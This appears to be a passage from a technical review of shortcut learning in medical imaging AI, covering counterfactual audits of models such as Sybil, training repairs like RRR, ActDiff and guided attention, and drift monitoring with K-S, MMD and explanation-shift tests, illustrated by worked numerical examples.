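The auditor copies the marker onto films that lack it, then computes the average change in score (Δ) and the share of films whose diagnosis changes. If the network relies on the marker, the score should rise for the disease associated with it in training. A marker of similar size and brightness with no such association should have little effect. The auditor can also compare the effect across diagnoses. For example, if a network has learned to treat PadChest's "R" marker as a sign of the scanner's maker, adding the marker should change the score for a collapsed lung more than the score for an enlarged heart.

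A crudely pasted marker has a visible seam, may hide anatomy, and may sit where no hospital would put it. Blending makes the seam less visible but can alter the object. Sobieski and colleagues had radiologists compare 110 pairs of original and transplanted nodules with different amounts of blending. Too little blending left visible flaws, too much changed the nodule, and 30% of the maximum gave the best results. The right amount for a marker or a wire would need to be tested separately.

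### Reconstructing the same scan with different settings

Software can reconstruct the same raw X-ray measurements with different settings, which makes it possible to test the effect of a reconstruction kernel even though a kernel can't be cut out of an image or pasted into one. Choi and colleagues describe paired CT images from five trials that were made this way. The patient, position and disease are identical in each pair, so any change in the score comes from the settings.

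Zhuang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Acquisition and Reconstruction Parameters*, applied this design to Sybil. They used raw data from 169 low-dose scans to make six versions of each scan, combining three kernels with two slice thicknesses. *A comparative analysis of image harmonization techniques* simulated lower radiation doses, at 10% and 25% of the original, by adding noise to the raw data from 100 scans.

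Suppose a developer suspects that a lung cancer model responds to the kernel, because most of the cancer scans in the training data came from a hospital that used a sharp one. The developer reconstructs five patients' scans twice, once with a smooth kernel and once with a sharp one, and runs the model on both versions. The numbers are invented, and a real test would need many more patients.

| Patient | Log odds, smooth | Log odds, sharp | Δ | Risk, smooth | Risk, sharp |
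|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.0 | −2.1 | 0.9 | 5% | 11% |
| 2 | −2.5 | −1.3 | 1.2 | 8% | 21% |
| 3 | −1.9 | −0.9 | 1.0 | 13% | 29% |
| 4 | −1.2 | −0.1 | 1.1 | 23% | 48% |
| 5 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 60% | 77% |

The sharp kernel adds 1.0 to the log odds on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 1.2. If the hospital calls back everyone with a risk of at least 20%, using the smooth kernel leads it to call back two patients, and using the sharp one leads it to call back four.

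Pairing makes this difference detectable in so few patients. If each group had five different people, the large variation between patients' scores would make the standard error more than ten times as large, and the difference could easily be mistaken for chance.

An attribution map would hardly show the effect because, like the brightness offset on the 10,000-pixel image, it is spread across the whole image. In a scan of 256 × 256 × 100 voxels (three-dimensional pixels), a nodule of 500 voxels that also contributed 1.0 would get about 13,000 times as much attribution per voxel as the kernel.

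The AUC would not reveal it either, because the model ranks the five patients in the same order with either kernel, so the AUC is the same whichever of them have cancer. Accounts of Sybil seem to conflict, and this may explain why, since its scores can move together without much effect on the AUC. Simon, Mikhael and colleagues (2024), in *Significance of Image Reconstruction Parameters for Future Lung Cancer Risk Prediction*, judged Sybil's predictive performance robust across kernels and slice thicknesses, although the best and worst combinations differed significantly for predictions two to four years ahead. *Vision-language model-based semantic-guided imaging biomarker for lung nodule malignancy prediction* cites evidence that Sybil's risk scores are sensitive to both settings.

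*CT Kernels Determine AI Accuracy in Lung Cancer Screening*, a trade report, describes a study in China of how scan settings affect an AI model. In that study, the kernel affected how many scans with important nodules the AI caught, but a modest change in slice thickness made little difference. Other models may respond differently.

In the worked case, the result confirms that the score depends on the kernel, but not that the model has learned the kernel as a shortcut. A sharp kernel can make the edge of a nodule clearer, which might be a legitimate reason for the score to change. The developer should repeat the test on patients without nodules. If their scores also rise, and a rise is what the training data would predict, a shortcut becomes the more likely explanation.

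A scanner could have produced each reconstructed version, so these images are less likely to look artificial than one with a region blanked out. An extreme kernel or a simulated dose may still produce images unlike any in the training data, so it makes sense to start with settings that appear in the training files. The main obstacle is getting the raw scan data, since finished images are not enough. Reconstruction also can't change anything that was fixed during the scan, such as the patient's position.

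### Generating a counterfactual image

The most laborious option is to produce a realistic counterfactual image with a generative model. To audit Sybil, Sobieski and colleagues trained a generator on small cubes from a large collection of lung screening scans. It learned to fill a missing area with what usually appears in such surroundings, so unusual objects tend to disappear.

They used Sybil's own attention map to choose regions, replaced the regions in every combination, and divided the change in log odds between them with a form of Shapley value that includes interactions between pairs. Five regions require 2⁵, or 32, runs of the model. For the nodules, they also calculated a relative contribution,

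(p − p\*) / p,

where p is the predicted risk for the original scan and p\* is the risk after replacement. They calculated the contribution of other regions in a similar way.

In one patient without cancer, half the predicted risk came from two symmetrical objects on the skin of the chest, which closer inspection showed were ECG electrodes. If Sybil had predicted a 20% risk, for instance, replacing the electrodes in the image would have reduced it to 10%. In other scans, Sybil responded to what looked like metal snaps on a hospital gown, a metal object behind the patient's back, and an enlarged thyroid.

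The researchers checked that Sybil didn't react to just any edit. Replacing random parts of the lung, away from nodules and high-attention regions, had almost no effect. Two radiologists also tried to tell 20 generated pieces of healthy tissue from 20 real ones, and their accuracy of 57% was not statistically different from guessing. But neither check covers the skin and air around an electrode, and the researchers acknowledge that generated images can introduce artefacts.

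The electrode result is good evidence that Sybil's output depended on those objects in that scan, but it doesn't show how many other patients are affected. Sobieski and colleagues suggest that Sybil associates electrodes with critical illness, and call such correlations unacceptable for deployment. The association is plausible, but Sybil might also mistake a small, dense object for a nodule. Checking whether electrodes and cancer diagnoses tend to occur together in the training scans would help to distinguish the two explanations.

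*RoentMod* instead adds disease to real chest X-rays. The user types a finding, such as "edema", and the software edits the X-ray while trying to preserve the patient's other anatomy. Two readers judged 93% of 800 edited X-rays realistic. The six findings that the researchers kept appeared in 89% to 99% of the X-rays edited to show them.

They added one finding at a time to films that originally had none, then measured the median change in percentile (the film's rank among the model's scores) for the other findings. For example, if the software adds fluid in the lungs and the film rises from the 40th to the 60th percentile for hernia, the change is 20 points, even though no hernia was added.

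All four existing models changed their predictions for findings that the software was not instructed to add. Ark+, a large model trained on several collections, did this least, but adding a lung mass still raised its predictions for other findings by 20 to 58 points. The models may have learned that one disease is a sign of another, or that sick patients tend to have several. Either would be a shortcut based on disease rather than the scanner.

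The test requires edits that add only the requested finding, but many also added an enlarged heart. This happened in 35% to 50% of films for most findings, and in 92% when the request was for fluid in the lungs. A model that raises its score for an enlarged heart on these films may be right. Using the median gives some protection when fewer than half the films gain an enlarged heart, but not at 92%. An auditor using such software should also run films through it without adding a disease, to see whether the editing alone changes the scores.

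### The artefact nobody thought to change

All these tests require someone to decide what to change. Covering the lungs can show that a model is using something else, but not what it is. Sybil's attention maps led the researchers to electrodes that probably no one would have thought to test. But this kind of search finds only regions that the map highlights, so it can miss a diffuse artefact.

For example, an auditor could miss a difference in timing between the pancreas scans. The normal scans began about 70 seconds after the contrast injection, and the cancer scans began after 80 to 85 seconds, which could make blood vessels and organs look slightly different throughout the image. An auditor might cover every marker, reconstruct every scan with three kernels and find no effect, even if the model detects the delay.

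## Judging a repair by its maps and by external tests

Once a team has confirmed that its model relies on a shortcut, it can change the training data, for example by balancing diagnoses across scanners, or change how the model learns. Some methods that change the learning retrain the network until its explanation maps highlight the anatomy. The new maps usually look better, but because training optimised them directly, a good map is weaker evidence that the model has stopped using the shortcut than it would be for a model trained without using the maps.

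### Penalising attribution outside a mask

For these methods, the developer needs a mask for each training image, with mᵢ = 1 at pixels where the disease could be and mᵢ = 0 elsewhere. A method called "right for the right reasons" (RRR) adds a penalty to the usual classification loss:

loss = classification loss + λ Σᵢ (1 − mᵢ) (∂s/∂xᵢ)².

Here, s is the sum of the log probabilities of all the classes, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty raises the loss only for attribution outside the mask, so training reduces that attribution. The finished model doesn't need masks.

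With two classes, the gradient in the penalty equals (1 − 2p) ∂z/∂xᵢ, where p is the predicted probability of disease and z is its log odds. The penalty is therefore zero when p = 0.5, so RRR barely constrains the network on films where its prediction is uncertain. A variant called GradMask avoids this by using the gradient of the difference between the two class scores.

Both methods penalise gradients, so a network pays no penalty for relying on a marker once its response to the marker has levelled off.

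Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, proposed a method called ActDiff that doesn't use a map at all. For each film x, the software makes a copy x′ in which it has shuffled the pixels outside the mask. It then penalises the distance between the network's internal features h for the two versions:

loss = classification loss + λ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖.

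If the features stay the same after the shuffle, the network can't be using anything that the shuffle destroyed.

### Guiding attention with a map of likely disease locations

Drawing a mask for every scan takes a lot of expert time. *Multi-scale, domain knowledge-guided attention + random forest* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) instead uses one map for all patients. Its model distinguishes idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis from other scarring lung diseases on CT.

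The map is based on scans from 102 patients with the disease, in which existing software labelled each voxel as fibrosis or not. Each voxel's value is the number of patients with fibrosis there, divided by the highest count at any voxel. For example, if 40 patients had fibrosis at one voxel and the highest count was 80, that voxel would get 0.5. The highest values lay near the outer edge of the lungs, where this disease usually appears.

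The network contains two trainable attention maps, one on a grid of 64 × 64 × 32 cells and one on a grid of 16 × 16 × 8. Training compares each with the disease map at the same resolution:

loss = diagnosis loss + λ₁ × mean|β₁ − D₁| + λ₂ × mean|β₂ − D₂|,

where β is an attention map and D is the disease map.

Without guidance, the average AUC in cross-validation was 0.93 and the attention maps were uninformative. The best of 36 settings of λ₁ and λ₂ gave 0.99, with attention near the edge of the lungs, but another setting gave only 0.76. On 176 held-out scans, the three best models had AUCs of 0.975 to 0.987. These scans came from the same studies as the training scans, and Yu and colleagues left tests on independent patients to future work.

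A guided attention map can also look right without mattering much to the diagnosis. Each attention layer passes on a mixture,

output = γ × (features weighted by attention) + (1 − γ) × (original features),

and the network learns γ, which starts at 0. If γ stayed near 0, the attention map would have almost no effect on the diagnosis, but the guidance term would still push it towards the lungs. Anyone judging such a model by its attention should check the final value of γ.

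### The two lung fibrosis diagnosis models

Choi and colleagues discuss two models trained for the same diagnosis with different amounts of guidance. Each model's AUC measures how well it ranks patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis above patients with other scarring lung diseases. The first model attended to areas outside the lungs and had an AUC of 0.972. The second attended to plausible areas inside the lungs and had an AUC of 0.943.

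Choi and colleagues prefer the second model because of its maps. They argue that the first may have overfitted to how the hospital acquired its scans, which a test set from the same sources couldn't show. This suspicion is reasonable, but the article reports no external test results for either model, so readers can't tell which would do better on a new scanner.

The gap of 0.029 is also too small to be strong evidence, because the unguided model's AUC in the 2023 study had a standard deviation of 0.07 across the five rounds of cross-validation.

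Better maps do not always come with a lower internal score. Choi and colleagues took the pair from *An automatic diagnosis of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF)* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), whose abstract gives an AUC of 0.972 without guidance and 0.988 with stronger guidance. The model with the better maps also had the higher score, so a team that had seen only those two figures would have had no conflict to resolve, but it would still have had no evidence about performance at other hospitals.

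Another result in the same article is more worrying for guided attention. The fibrosis diagnosis model described earlier did worse on scans reconstructed with different settings, and Choi and colleagues cite the 2023 guided-attention paper for this result. Yu's 2021 doctoral dissertation, *Domain Knowledge-Assisted Methods for a Weakly Supervised Task*, describes running the group's models, including guided ones, on paired scans of this kind. If the model that did worse was guided, as the citation suggests, attending to the lungs did not protect it from a change in slice thickness or exposure.

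### Testing whether performance follows the maps

Viviano and colleagues first assumed that models with good maps also generalise well. To test this, they built two chest X-ray tasks in which a shortcut correlated with the label during training, and the correlation reversed at test time.

In the first task, a network had to recognise an enlarged heart. In the training set, 90% of the films with an enlarged heart came from PadChest and 10% from NIH, and these proportions were reversed in the test set. The mask was a circle that left out the edges of the film, where the two collections differed visibly. In the second task, the network had to recognise pneumonia, and the shortcut was the direction of the X-ray beam. The masks were boxes that experts had drawn around the pneumonia.

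The researchers trained each kind of network ten times. To score a map, they took as many of its highest-scoring pixels as the mask contained, then divided the overlap between those pixels and the mask by the area the two covered together. A score of 1 is a perfect match. These are the average results, using maps from integrated gradients:

| Training method | Hospital shortcut: AUC | Hospital shortcut: map score | Beam shortcut: AUC | Beam shortcut: map score |
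|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Only on films with the outside shuffled | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial (a second network tries to tell masked films from whole ones by their features) | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

In the beam task, the ordinary network had an AUC of 0.20, far below chance, so it had mostly learned the direction of the beam. ActDiff raised the AUC to 0.68, the best result in that task, but lowered the map score from 0.05 to 0.02, so someone choosing a repair by its maps would have rejected it. GradMask had one of the two highest map scores, but its AUC was no better than guessing.

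The hospital task gives slightly more support for judging a repair by its maps, since ActDiff and GradMask improved both the maps and the AUC. But the highest AUC came from a method that hardly changed the maps, and the differences in AUC were small compared with the variation between the ten runs. Across all runs, Viviano and colleagues found no positive correlation between map score and AUC in either X-ray task.

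On artificial images, where the task was to count crosses and the shortcut was a small box in a bottom corner, the methods that moved attribution away from the box also improved performance. These penalties suit a shortcut like the box, which was a localised artefact entirely outside the mask. But a hospital's image processing and the direction of the beam affect the whole film, so some of their traces remain inside any mask.

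None of the repairs brought performance back to normal. When neither training nor test films contained the shortcut, ordinary networks had AUCs of 0.93 for an enlarged heart and 0.76 for pneumonia. In that setting, ActDiff lowered the AUCs to 0.63 and 0.60. The repairs also had an advantage that most developers lack, because the researchers chose settings and stopping points using validation films on which the shortcut was already reversed, as it was in the test.

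Both collections contributed to training, so this wasn't strictly an external test. The shifts were also extreme and the datasets small, and Viviano and colleagues say that stronger conclusions need tests in more settings. The attribution method could partly explain the low map scores. Either way, the map was a poor guide for a developer trying to tell which repair had worked.

### Mask supervision in 2026

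Developers still use maps as targets. Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, wanted to reduce what they call framing sensitivity, meaning a model's dependence on borders, text and other surroundings of the lungs. They used class activation maps, a forerunner of Grad-CAM. A second network learns to tell these maps from real lung masks, and the classifier's loss includes a term that falls as its maps become harder to tell apart from masks:

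loss = classification loss + 0.5 × adversarial loss.

The second network never receives the X-ray, so it can check only whether a map has the general shape of a pair of lungs.

The researchers trained nine kinds of network with and without this term on a public collection of films labelled COVID-19, viral pneumonia, other lung opacity or normal. Adding the term lowered the share of attribution outside the lungs by about 0.05 in all nine. It also raised the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive predictions that are correct, by 0.02 to 0.03. In DenseNet-121, a standard network, the share outside the lungs fell from 0.325 to 0.270 and F1 rose from 0.898 to 0.926. The proportion of predictions that changed when the software rotated the film fell from 11.8% to 9.8%.

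The maps and internal performance improved together. Batchuluun and colleagues did not measure external performance, which they list as a limitation. They also describe a plan to alter the area around the lungs while leaving the lungs unchanged. However, the measures they report are rotation, which also moves the lungs, and the share of the map outside the lungs, which training had reduced.

Even the internal scores may be unreliable. The researchers brought each class to 5,000 films before splitting the data, but the viral pneumonia class had only 1,345 originals. The rest were flipped, rotated, blurred or brightened copies, so versions of one patient's film could have ended up in both the training and test sets. The detailed results for DenseNet-121 cover 2,000 films, although the text describes test sets of 9,000.

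### Separating the shortcut from the disease

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared repairs that don't depend on location. Their networks reduce each image to four numbers, two for predicting the disease (z₁) and two for predicting the known shortcut (z₂). Training then penalises any statistical dependence between the pairs:

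loss = prediction loss + λ D(z₁, z₂).

One choice for D is distance correlation, which is zero only if the two pairs are independent. The researchers also tried rebalancing, which repeats rare combinations of disease and shortcut during training until the two are no longer associated.

They built training sets in which the disease and the shortcut matched in 95% of images. One set contained CheXpert films, with fluid around the lung as the disease and the patient's sex as the shortcut. Another contained retinal scans, with deposits called drusen as the disease and a planted diffuse artefact as the shortcut. The artefact was made with a filter that removes most of one narrow band of fine detail from the whole image. The table gives AUCs on test sets with no association between disease and shortcut ("balanced") and with the association reversed.

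| Training method | X-rays, balanced | X-rays, reversed | Retina, no filter | Retina, balanced | Retina, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Both | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Using both methods worked best, though on the X-rays nearly all of the gain came from rebalancing. Müller and Berens did not test on images from an outside hospital or compute attribution maps, so their study can't show whether performance changed with the maps. It does show that a developer can measure a repair's effect without a map, even when the artefact is diffuse.

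The ordinary network scored 0.99 on retinal scans without the filter, although it relied on the filter enough to fall to 0.74 when the association reversed. An artefact that is absent from every image can't change how the model ranks patients. A flawed model could therefore get an excellent AUC at an outside hospital with a single scanner.

### How a diffuse artefact survives inside the lung

The brightness offset on the 10,000-pixel image shows how a repaired model can fail while its maps look perfect. Suppose the lungs cover 4,000 of the pixels, and the developer has retrained the model until every weight outside them is zero:

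f(x) = 0.002 × (sum of brightness inside the lungs) + b.

A lesion still adds 1.0 to the score, and on the old scanner an alarm threshold of 0.7 perfectly separates patients with a lesion from those without. The new scanner brightens every pixel by 0.1 units, which now adds 4,000 × 0.1 × 0.002 = 0.8 to the score, down from 2.0 before the repair. A healthy patient therefore scores 0.8, so the model flags everyone.

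No attribution falls outside the lungs, so the penalty is zero. In a patient with a lesion, the lesion still dominates the map. The AUC at the new hospital is perfect, because patients with the lesion score 1.8 and healthy patients score 0.8. The problem shows up only in the specificity, which has fallen from 100% to 0%.

Noise and blur can remain as shortcuts in the same way, since a network can measure an image's texture from the lungs alone. Zech and colleagues found that a single region of an NIH film was usually enough to identify its source. Viviano and colleagues note that their methods can't reliably remove a shortcut that lies inside the mask.

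### What should decide whether to accept a repair

An external test should come first, because it measures the outcome that matters. The developer runs the old and repaired models on the same patients, from hospitals whose data were not used for training or for choosing λ. The developer should report the AUC, along with sensitivity and specificity at the threshold the hospital will use. At least one test set should break the link between the artefact and the disease. If no outside hospital can provide one, the developer can select patients from its own data so that the link is reversed, as in the two experiments above. This tests whether the model still relies on the known shortcut, but not how it performs on images from an unfamiliar scanner.

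As further evidence, the developer repeats the edit that confirmed the fault, such as swapping the side marker or reconstructing the scan with another kernel, and checks that the change in log odds is now close to zero. This can catch a shortcut that an external test misses because the outside hospital's data share it. The developer should also repeat the edits for the other suspected shortcuts because, as Müller and Berens warn, a model may switch to another shortcut once training has suppressed the first.

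The map comes last in judging a repair, and it is most useful when made with a method that training didn't optimise, such as occlusion for a model trained with a gradient penalty. An odd map is a reason to run another intervention, but a good map can't make up for a failed or missing test. By this standard, Choi and colleagues' preference for the second fibrosis model is a hypothesis, which they could test by running both models on scans from a hospital that contributed no data to either.

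## Monitoring for shift after deployment

A model can pass an external test and still fail a year later because the hospital has bought a new scanner, changed a protocol or started treating different patients. The surest check is to keep measuring sensitivity and specificity, but this takes many labelled scans. If 5% of patients have the disease, a hospital needs about 2,000 labelled scans to find 100 positive ones. Even then, a measured sensitivity of 80% is uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way. The labels may also arrive weeks late, for example when they depend on a biopsy.

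A drift monitor doesn't have to wait for labels. It compares recent scans with a reference set from a period when the model was known to work, but it can only detect that something has changed.

### What a drift monitor compares

A monitor can compare four kinds of data, and each has its own blind spots.

| Compared | Example | Likely to catch | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Scanner maker, slice thickness, patient's age | A new scanner that the file header names | Anything nobody records |
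| Internal features | The numbers a network computes from each image | Changes in scanner, protocol or patient population | Modest changes in prevalence |
| Outputs | The predicted probability of disease | Changes in prevalence | Scanner changes that barely move the scores |
| Attributions | The share of attribution outside the lungs | In theory, changes in which parts of the image drive the score | Changes in what the same image means for the patient |

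### How a two-sample test works

Two batches of scans always differ a little by chance. A two-sample test estimates how often a difference as large as the observed one would occur if both batches came from the same distribution.

For a single number per scan, such as the model's output, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (K-S) test. It measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions,

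D = max over t of |F_ref(t) − F_new(t)|,

where F(t) is the fraction of scans with a value of t or less. Suppose 60% of 2,000 reference scans have a predicted probability of 0.2 or less, but only 45% of the new scans do, and the gap is smaller everywhere else. Then D is 0.15. At the usual 5% level, the test reports a shift if D exceeds roughly

1.36 × √((n + m) / nm),

where n and m are the sizes of the two batches. With 500 new scans the threshold is 0.07, so the test reports a shift. With 50 new scans it is 0.19, and the same gap could easily be chance.

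A model with 14 outputs needs 14 tests, which makes a false alarm more likely than with a single test. The Bonferroni correction offsets this by dividing the 5% significance level by the number of tests.

Internal features need a different test, because each image has a long list of them. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) treats each list as a point in space and uses a similarity κ that is close to 1 for neighbouring points and close to 0 for distant ones:

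MMD² = (average κ within the reference batch) + (average κ within the new batch) − 2 × (average κ between the batches).

If both batches come from the same distribution, images resemble those in the other batch as much as those in their own, and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is close to zero. To decide whether a value is large, the software pools the images, then repeatedly splits them at random into two batches of the original sizes and recalculates MMD. The p-value is the fraction of random splits that give an MMD at least as large as that of the original batches.

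The third option is to train a classifier to tell reference scans from new ones. An AUC of about 0.5 on held-out scans means the classifier has detected no difference. Roschewitz and colleagues consider this method impractical for continuous monitoring because every new batch needs a new classifier.

### Explanation shift

Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, proposed running such a comparison on attributions. Their reasoning is that a test on the inputs also responds to changes the model ignores, while a test on the outputs can miss changes that cancel out. They define explanation shift as

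d(S(f, D_train), S(f, D_new)),

where S(f, D) is the set of attributions that model f produces on data D, and d is any measure of distance between distributions.

The detector computes a model's SHAP values for held-out data from the original source and for the new data, then trains a logistic regression to tell the two sets apart. An AUC well above 0.5 signals a shift, and the regression's coefficients show which features account for it.

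Mougan and colleagues developed the method on tabular data, where each column has a fixed meaning, such as age or income. They tested it on three artificial examples with 50,000 samples each:

- **A changed relationship.** The model predicts the product of two variables, and the correlation between them rises from 0 to 0.2. K-S tests on each variable find nothing (p = 0.33 and 0.60), but the same tests on the SHAP values give p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷.
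- **An unused variable.** A third variable that has no bearing on the target increases by 1. The test on that input reports a shift, while the tests on the SHAP values and predictions correctly report none.
- **Changes that cancel.** The model adds two variables, one between 0 and 1 and the other between 1 and 2. In the new data they swap ranges. The predictions have the same distribution as before, but the SHAP values for each variable change completely.

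The first example makes attributions look better than they are because it compares them with a weak alternative, testing the variables one at a time. Mougan and colleagues' comparison shows that testing the inputs jointly also detects the changed correlation. But joint tests raise a false alarm in the second example, so attributions keep some advantage.

The third example is also supposed to favour attributions, but it shows how they could mislead a hospital. The correct answer is still the sum of the two variables, so the model is as accurate as before, yet a monitor would report an enormous shift in its explanations. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) uses the same example to make the milder point that explanations can shift without a shift in predictions.

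If the distribution of a model's predictions changes, the distribution of its SHAP values must change too, because the SHAP values for each scan add up to the prediction minus a constant. A test on the full SHAP values can therefore, in principle, detect any change that a test on the predictions can, but it can need more scans because it has to find the change among many more numbers.

Mougan and colleagues trained a model on real data from Californians in 2014 to predict whether a person's journey to work took more than 20 minutes. They then applied it to 2018 data from every state and Puerto Rico. The explanations changed least in California and most in Puerto Rico, where citizenship status contributed most to the difference. An analyst could follow up a lead like this. But the researchers say that the method can't predict a loss of accuracy or detect a change in the relationship between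 the inputs and the correct answer. They call its usefulness for images an open question.

Images raise two problems that tabular data does not. The same pixel may show rib in one patient and lung in the next, so a monitor has to reduce each attribution map to a few summary numbers, which loses information. Attribution monitoring may also lose its advantage of ignoring changes in variables the model doesn't use. Image maps can highlight an object whether or not it helps predict the class, as they did with the watermarks in Clark and colleagues' study, so a new side marker might trigger an alert even though it had no bearing on the diagnosis.

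### Attributions when MRI contrast and texture change

Changes in acquisition can coincide with changes in attribution maps. You and Reyes (2022) studied this in *Influence of contrast and texture based image modifications on the performance*, using networks that outline grey matter, white matter and fluid in brain MRI.

Researchers simulated brain MRI scans so that they could vary the scanner settings without varying the patients. They produced 21,000 images by combining the anatomy of 500 real brains with 42 protocols, which differed in two timing settings that control contrast. They also varied the contrast of the training and test images independently, with 41 levels for each, and did the same for texture by smoothing or sharpening. For each pairing of training and test settings, they measured the overlap between the network's outlines and the correct ones on a scale where 1 is perfect.

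Contrast had a large effect on the overlap. With unmodified images, the overlap was 0.81 for grey matter and 0.84 for white matter. The best combination of training and test contrast raised it to 0.90 and 0.91, while changes in texture raised it to only 0.84 and 0.86. Strongly increasing the contrast in training and reducing it in testing lowered the overlap for white matter almost to zero.

You and Reyes then computed integrated gradients for the best, worst and unmodified combinations, using a subset of brains and one protocol. In the best cases, the attribution for grey matter was concentrated along its border with white matter. In the worst cases, more of it fell inside the white matter, where there was no reason for it. Texture had a similar but weaker effect.

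They call this an attention shift and suggest using such patterns as fingerprints to detect failing models. The idea is reasonable, but they judged the maps by eye and say that a way to measure the effect is still needed. They also compared the best and worst combinations, which differed in their training images as well as their test images, so the maps came from different networks. A drift monitor tracks a single fixed network, and the study doesn't show how much its maps would change when a hospital slightly alters a protocol.

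### Evidence from real scans

There is little evidence on whether monitoring attributions catches real shift in radiology. *Exploiting XAI maps to improve MS lesion segmentation and detection in MRI* (2024) describes a check of this kind on real scans. The goal was to use saliency maps to separate true multiple sclerosis lesions from false detections, which would work only if the maps looked alike in the training and test data. The study compared the mean, maximum and minimum of each map between the two sets using a Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than in the other. The test set had maps for 3,050 true lesions and 1,818 false ones, and the training set had about 21,000 maps.

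A drift monitor would make this same calculation, but the researchers used it once, to rule out a difference between two parts of their own data. They included no scans with a known change of scanner, so their result doesn't show how often such a test would detect a new scanner.

Chapagai and colleagues compared chest X-ray maps across hospitals, which is closer to what a monitor would face. The result is discouraging because the maps moved in the same direction whether the network's AUC fell or rose.

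### A rise from 0.12 to 0.14

In a hypothetical example, a hospital monitors its pneumonia model by measuring what share of each map's attribution falls outside the lungs. Over a large reference set, the mean share is 0.12, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Soon after the hospital installs a new X-ray machine, the mean rises to 0.14.

The usual test divides the change by its standard error:

z = (0.14 − 0.12) / (0.05 / √n).

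With 200 new scans, z is 5.7, and the probability of a change this large by chance is less than one in ten million. With 20 new scans, z is 1.8, and the probability is about 7%. The maps change by the same amount in both cases, but z is higher with more scans because it measures how sure the hospital can be that the mean has moved, not how much the move matters.

The change is small. If the shares are normally distributed, a randomly chosen new scan has a higher share than a randomly chosen reference scan 61% of the time, compared with 50% if nothing had changed.

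A larger share of attribution outside the lungs also doesn't mean that the model relies more on what is there. Suppose the average map originally had 0.12 units of attribution outside the lungs and 0.88 inside. If the hospital starts to see milder pneumonia, the amount inside might drop to 0.74 while the amount outside stays the same. The share outside would then rise from 0.12 to 0.14 (0.12 / 0.86). The new machine might also produce sharper edges along the ribs and shoulders, which some attribution methods highlight regardless of what the model has learned.

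Even if the model does respond more to something outside the lungs, its diagnoses may be no worse, and the hospital needs labels to check whether they are.

A steady share does not guarantee safety either. The share would have stayed at zero in the brightness example, even as the repaired model failed on the new scanner. In the portable X-ray example, neither the outputs nor the attributions would have differed between the first two hospitals.

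The hospital also has to choose how often to test. If it runs one test a week at the 5% level, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Raising the threshold to z = 3 cuts this to 13%, but the test will then miss smaller shifts. Both figures assume that scans are independent, but repeat scans of the same patient are not, so the actual false alarm rate may be higher.

### Monitors that use no explanations

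The better-tested monitors for medical images compare metadata, features and outputs. CheXstray, which Merkow, Soin and colleagues presented in 2023, combines all three for chest X-rays. It reads metadata from the file header, compresses each image into a short list of numbers, records the diagnostic model's outputs, and merges the changes into one score. Roschewitz and colleagues point out that metadata can help narrow down the source of a shift but reveals only changes in the details a hospital records.

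Kore and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested three detectors on a real shift, the arrival of COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They found that the model's overall performance was a poor indicator of data drift, and that detection depended heavily on the number of scans. A monitor may therefore correctly detect a change in the patients while the usual performance figures look normal.

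Roschewitz and colleagues give the most detailed figures and also tried to identify the kind of shift. They used chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina. They created shifts by choosing which images went into each batch, for example by raising the proportion from one scanner, and repeated each test 200 times.

Their output monitor runs one K-S test per class. Their feature monitor runs an MMD test on features from a self-supervised network, meaning one that learned to summarise images without any diagnostic labels. The diagnostic model's own features are a worse choice, because training pushes them towards the disease and away from details such as the patient's sex. In a reply to reviewers, Roschewitz and colleagues gave these detection rates for batches of 1,000 chest X-rays from PadChest:

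| Monitor | Change in prevalence | Change in proportion of women | Change of scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 100% | 5% | 75% |
| Features | 65% | 100% | 100% |

The 5% detection rate is no better than chance, since the tests also report a shift about 5% of the time when there is none. Running both monitors together gave an average detection rate of nearly 100%. Combining them takes little extra work because the self-supervised network can be one already trained on everyday photographs, so the hospital doesn't have to train anything.

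Roschewitz and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark on retinal images in which MMD tests on features were less accurate than tests on outputs. The choice of network that produces the features probably matters a great deal, since in their own experiments a network with random parameters was much worse at detecting scanner changes in mammograms.

To identify the type of shift, the method first estimates the new prevalence from the model's outputs. If the reference set has 5% positive scans and the estimate for the new batch is 12%, the method resamples the reference set until 12% of it is positive, then repeats the tests.

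- If the features now match, the method attributes the shift to prevalence.
- If the features still differ, the images themselves have changed, which the researchers call covariate shift. This includes both acquisition and population shift.
- If the features still differ but the outputs, which differed before, now match, the method reports both kinds.

The method correctly identified changes in prevalence 85% of the time on average with 500 images and 95% with 1,000. It identified changes of scanner 89% of the time with 500 images or 250 mammography exams. Combined changes were harder to identify. When both the scanner and the prevalence changed in PadChest, the method was correct 77% of the time with 1,000 images.

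A hospital that mistakes the effect of a new scanner for a rise in disease might recalibrate the model's probabilities and make them worse. One reviewer asked how the method could tell a real change in prevalence from a model that works badly on new data. The concern is fair because the estimated prevalence comes from the model's own outputs. Another reviewer noted that the researchers hadn't tested whether knowing the type of shift leads to a better repair.

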